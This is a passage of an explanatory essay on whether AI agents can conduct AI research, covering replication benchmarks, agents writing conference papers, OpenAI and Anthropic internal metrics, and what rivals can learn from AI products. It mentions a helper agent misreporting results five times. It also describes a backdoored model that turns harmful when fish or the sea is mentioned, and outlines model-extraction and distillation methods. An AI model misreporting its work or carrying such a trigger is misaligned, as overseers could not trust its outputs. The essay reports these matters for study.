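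Several newer benchmarks set similar tasks:

- *MLReplicate* (2026) uses outstanding papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference and combines automatic grading with human experts.
- *RECLAIM* (2026) covers 100 papers. For each, the agent has to recover one central result within a stated margin. Some of the papers' authors never released any code, so a model is less likely to have seen a finished version in training.
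- *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to other sciences. The agent's work has to run again from scratch and regenerate the evidence, so a plausible final number isn't enough.

Even a complete paper is less helpful than a reference program. If the paper reports a final result of 74% and an agent gets 71%, the agent can tell that something is wrong, but not which of dozens of choices caused the difference. It also can't query the paper about a setting that the authors forgot to mention.

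### Research with a score to improve

In some research problems, the aim is to improve a number, such as the time it takes to train a small language model to a given quality. Agents can make progress on these problems by trial and error, because the score shows which of two attempts is better even if nobody knows the best possible result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents have beaten human experts at such tasks, including speeding up the training of small models and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

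How far this undermines the main objection depends on how much of AI development works this way, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If companies improve their models mostly by raising scores on well-defined tests, agents could greatly speed up development without choosing good research questions. Safety research would probably benefit less, because there is no agreed way to score whether a model would deceive its developers.

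### Safety papers with most of the findings hidden

A 2026 experiment measured only how well AI models choose what to test next. Seven models were given just the main finding of each of four recent AI safety papers and asked to propose up to 64 further experiments. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven, then counted how many of each paper's hidden experiments the proposals matched.

The results varied more between papers than between models. With 64 proposals each, the models collectively found all eight hidden claims in one paper but only two of seven in another. The harder paper was about a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes using poisonous fish. That model seemed safe in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the hidden claims applied this finding to inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for bad behaviour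 during training so that the model doesn't adopt it more widely. None of the models' proposals made that connection.

The models proposed other sensible experiments, such as having a tester try to discover the trigger without seeing the training data. These received no credit because the authors hadn't run them. The score therefore measures how well a model predicts which experiments particular researchers ran, which is only loosely related to the quality of its ideas. The budget of 64 proposals was also generous, since a real research team would have to decide which to run.

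The designers asked each model whether it recognised the papers, and reported that two of the smaller models had memorised one of them. A critic pointed out that one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released before that paper. The designers conceded the error and instead asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title. No model could name any of that paper's authors. Three models named four of the fish paper's five authors, but they may have guessed, because much the same team had written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject.

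The critic suggested asking models to recall a paper's details instead, and comparing their answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen the paper. Both sides came to think that memorisation had probably not affected the results. The critic was more concerned about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. This is a warning for other benchmarks too, because a model's claim to remember something is poor evidence that it does.

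### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents only a research question and some background. They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the findings. Some of the original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

The first question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The second was how to detect when new data are too different for a model that makes predictions from tables to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 of credits for the model, further credits for graphics processors, and full internet access. The researchers stepped in only to fix a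 fault in the agent software, extend the five-day deadline by a day, and request a more readable draft.

The authors gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. They did find a few minor results interesting and noted that the agents' initial ideas resembled their own.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors. This part of the study, which did not require a reference program, supports the first two steps of the inference.

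The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do with their results. One set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on a method after 5. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours on weak evidence, and spent much of the remaining time arguing that no good method existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". When reviewers criticised an experiment's design, the agents usually added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

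Both agents also left more than half of their model credits unspent. ProgramBench's agents also stopped well short of their limits when they had no tests to show them what was wrong. But the research agents did get a warning from the AI reviewers they could send drafts to. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds.

A reliable AI reviewer could partly take the place of a reference program. Agents could check their research against its verdicts, and developers could use the verdicts to train better research agents. The AI reviewers in the study found many of the same faults as the human experts, although they gave minor complaints as much prominence as serious ones. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

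Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had invented or hidden results to make a paper more attractive. In five cases a helper agent misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have released the reviews and most of the records for others to check. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, it failed in similar ways, though it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

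Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model even in July. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The grades are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The contrast between good engineering and poor judgement is more likely to have lasted, and later studies have found something similar.

### Follow-up papers and new questions

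*Into the Unknown* (2026) left even the research question to the agents. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that each submission had to pass three stages. The first checked integrity, including whether the reported numbers came from recorded results and whether the described method matched the code. The second checked completeness, and the third checked whether the work met the standard a scientist in the field would expect.

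None of the 135 submissions passed all three stages, and only 21 passed the first. Of those, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5. As in MirrorCode, the rule is strict, since a submission that misses one criterion fails the stage. When the testers required only 90% of the integrity criteria, Opus 5.5 passed on nine papers instead of four, but six of the nine agents still passed on none.

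GPT-6 Astra also graded the submissions, so its lead over the other models needs to be confirmed by a different judge. Its own papers failed too, which bias towards its own work would not explain.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and considered them good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference. Nobody had checked whether these reviewers' judgements matched human decisions. Human experts can also misjudge untested ideas. In earlier studies summarised in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but this advantage disappeared once experts had carried out the ideas.

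### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

Researchers at AI companies can give agents the parts of a project that agents do well, so the agents can contribute without managing the whole project alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to measure how much agents contribute.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, explains the company's method. An AI classifier judges whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results of a November update, which used a revised method. The percentages are for tasks completed without human intervention:

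| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone. Researchers might now delegate harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or they might have learned which tasks agents do well.

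Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Both are engineering, so the second step of the inference is too simple. An agent monitoring a run mainly has to recognise faults, whereas code that runs a model has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. ProgramBench and MirrorCode require neither speed nor integration with an existing system.

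In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day seems low for that, but the intern works under human direction. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

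*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development that Claude leads, along with measures of agent oversight and computing power use. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic made the estimate. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

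By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person, and none was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how abrupt the change was. A task counts only once AI goes from collaborating on it to leading it, so many tasks already close to that threshold could cross it within a few months. The ratings also come from the company's own model and may misstate how much people contributed.

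OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research work, so the two aren't comparable. Neither measures how much faster research is going. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the formula above would give a speed-up of only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

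The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment that tested judgement directly by having Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, which is evidence that models can learn judgement. But choosing one good step is easier than managing a project for six days, when an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

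Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The evidence supports the narrower inference that agents can already do much of the engineering in AI research, while people still have to choose the questions and judge the results.

### What a rival can learn from an AI product

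If AI speeds up AI research, companies have more reason to protect their methods from rivals who might use agents to copy them. How much a rival can copy depends on which part of the product it studies. In a coding tool such as Claude Code, the agent software runs on the customer's computer, while the model runs on the company's servers and sends back only its output.

The agent software offers little protection. Monperrus showed that an agent can build a small coding agent from a short specification, and OpenAI publishes the source code of its own tool, Codex. Sigrid Jin's Python rewrite of Claude Code is weaker evidence of what agents can do from behaviour alone, because it started from source code that Anthropic had accidentally published. That code contained details that a customer might never discover, such as how the program handles rare errors. Jin's copy didn't include Claude, so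 its users still need access to a model.

A company's rivals can treat its AI model as a reference program by asking it any questions they like and recording the answers. Training a new model on these answers is called distillation. This can transfer many of the original's abilities, but the copy may behave differently on questions the rival never asked the original, just as a copy of `redate` may behave differently on dates in 1752 if its maker never tried one. AI companies generally forbid customers to train competing models this way, and they can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of requests.

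Outputs can also reveal part of how a model is built. A language model's last layer turns $d$ internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only about $d$ independent ways, however many lists the model produces. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues used this to learn $d$ for two older OpenAI models, and recovered the whole last layer of each for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces to make this harder.

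The last layer is a small part of a model, and outputs alone can't determine all the other weights. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output the same. But a rival only needs a model that works as well, not the exact weights.

Training data and methods are much better hidden. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, but this exposes only fragments of it. A company can see that a competitor's model has become better at mathematics without learning which data or technique caused the improvement. An agent rebuilding gotree could usually test a guess almost immediately, but the company may need to train its own model to test one, which can take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

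As agents get better at reproducing papers, publishing a paper without its code will protect a company less, so the company may withhold the paper too. Even knowing that an approach worked could help a rival. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on reasonable ideas after a few weak experiments, and might have persisted if they had known that one of those ideas would succeed.

Stealing the model's weights would bypass most of these obstacles, because a thief with enough computing power could run the model without knowing how it was trained.
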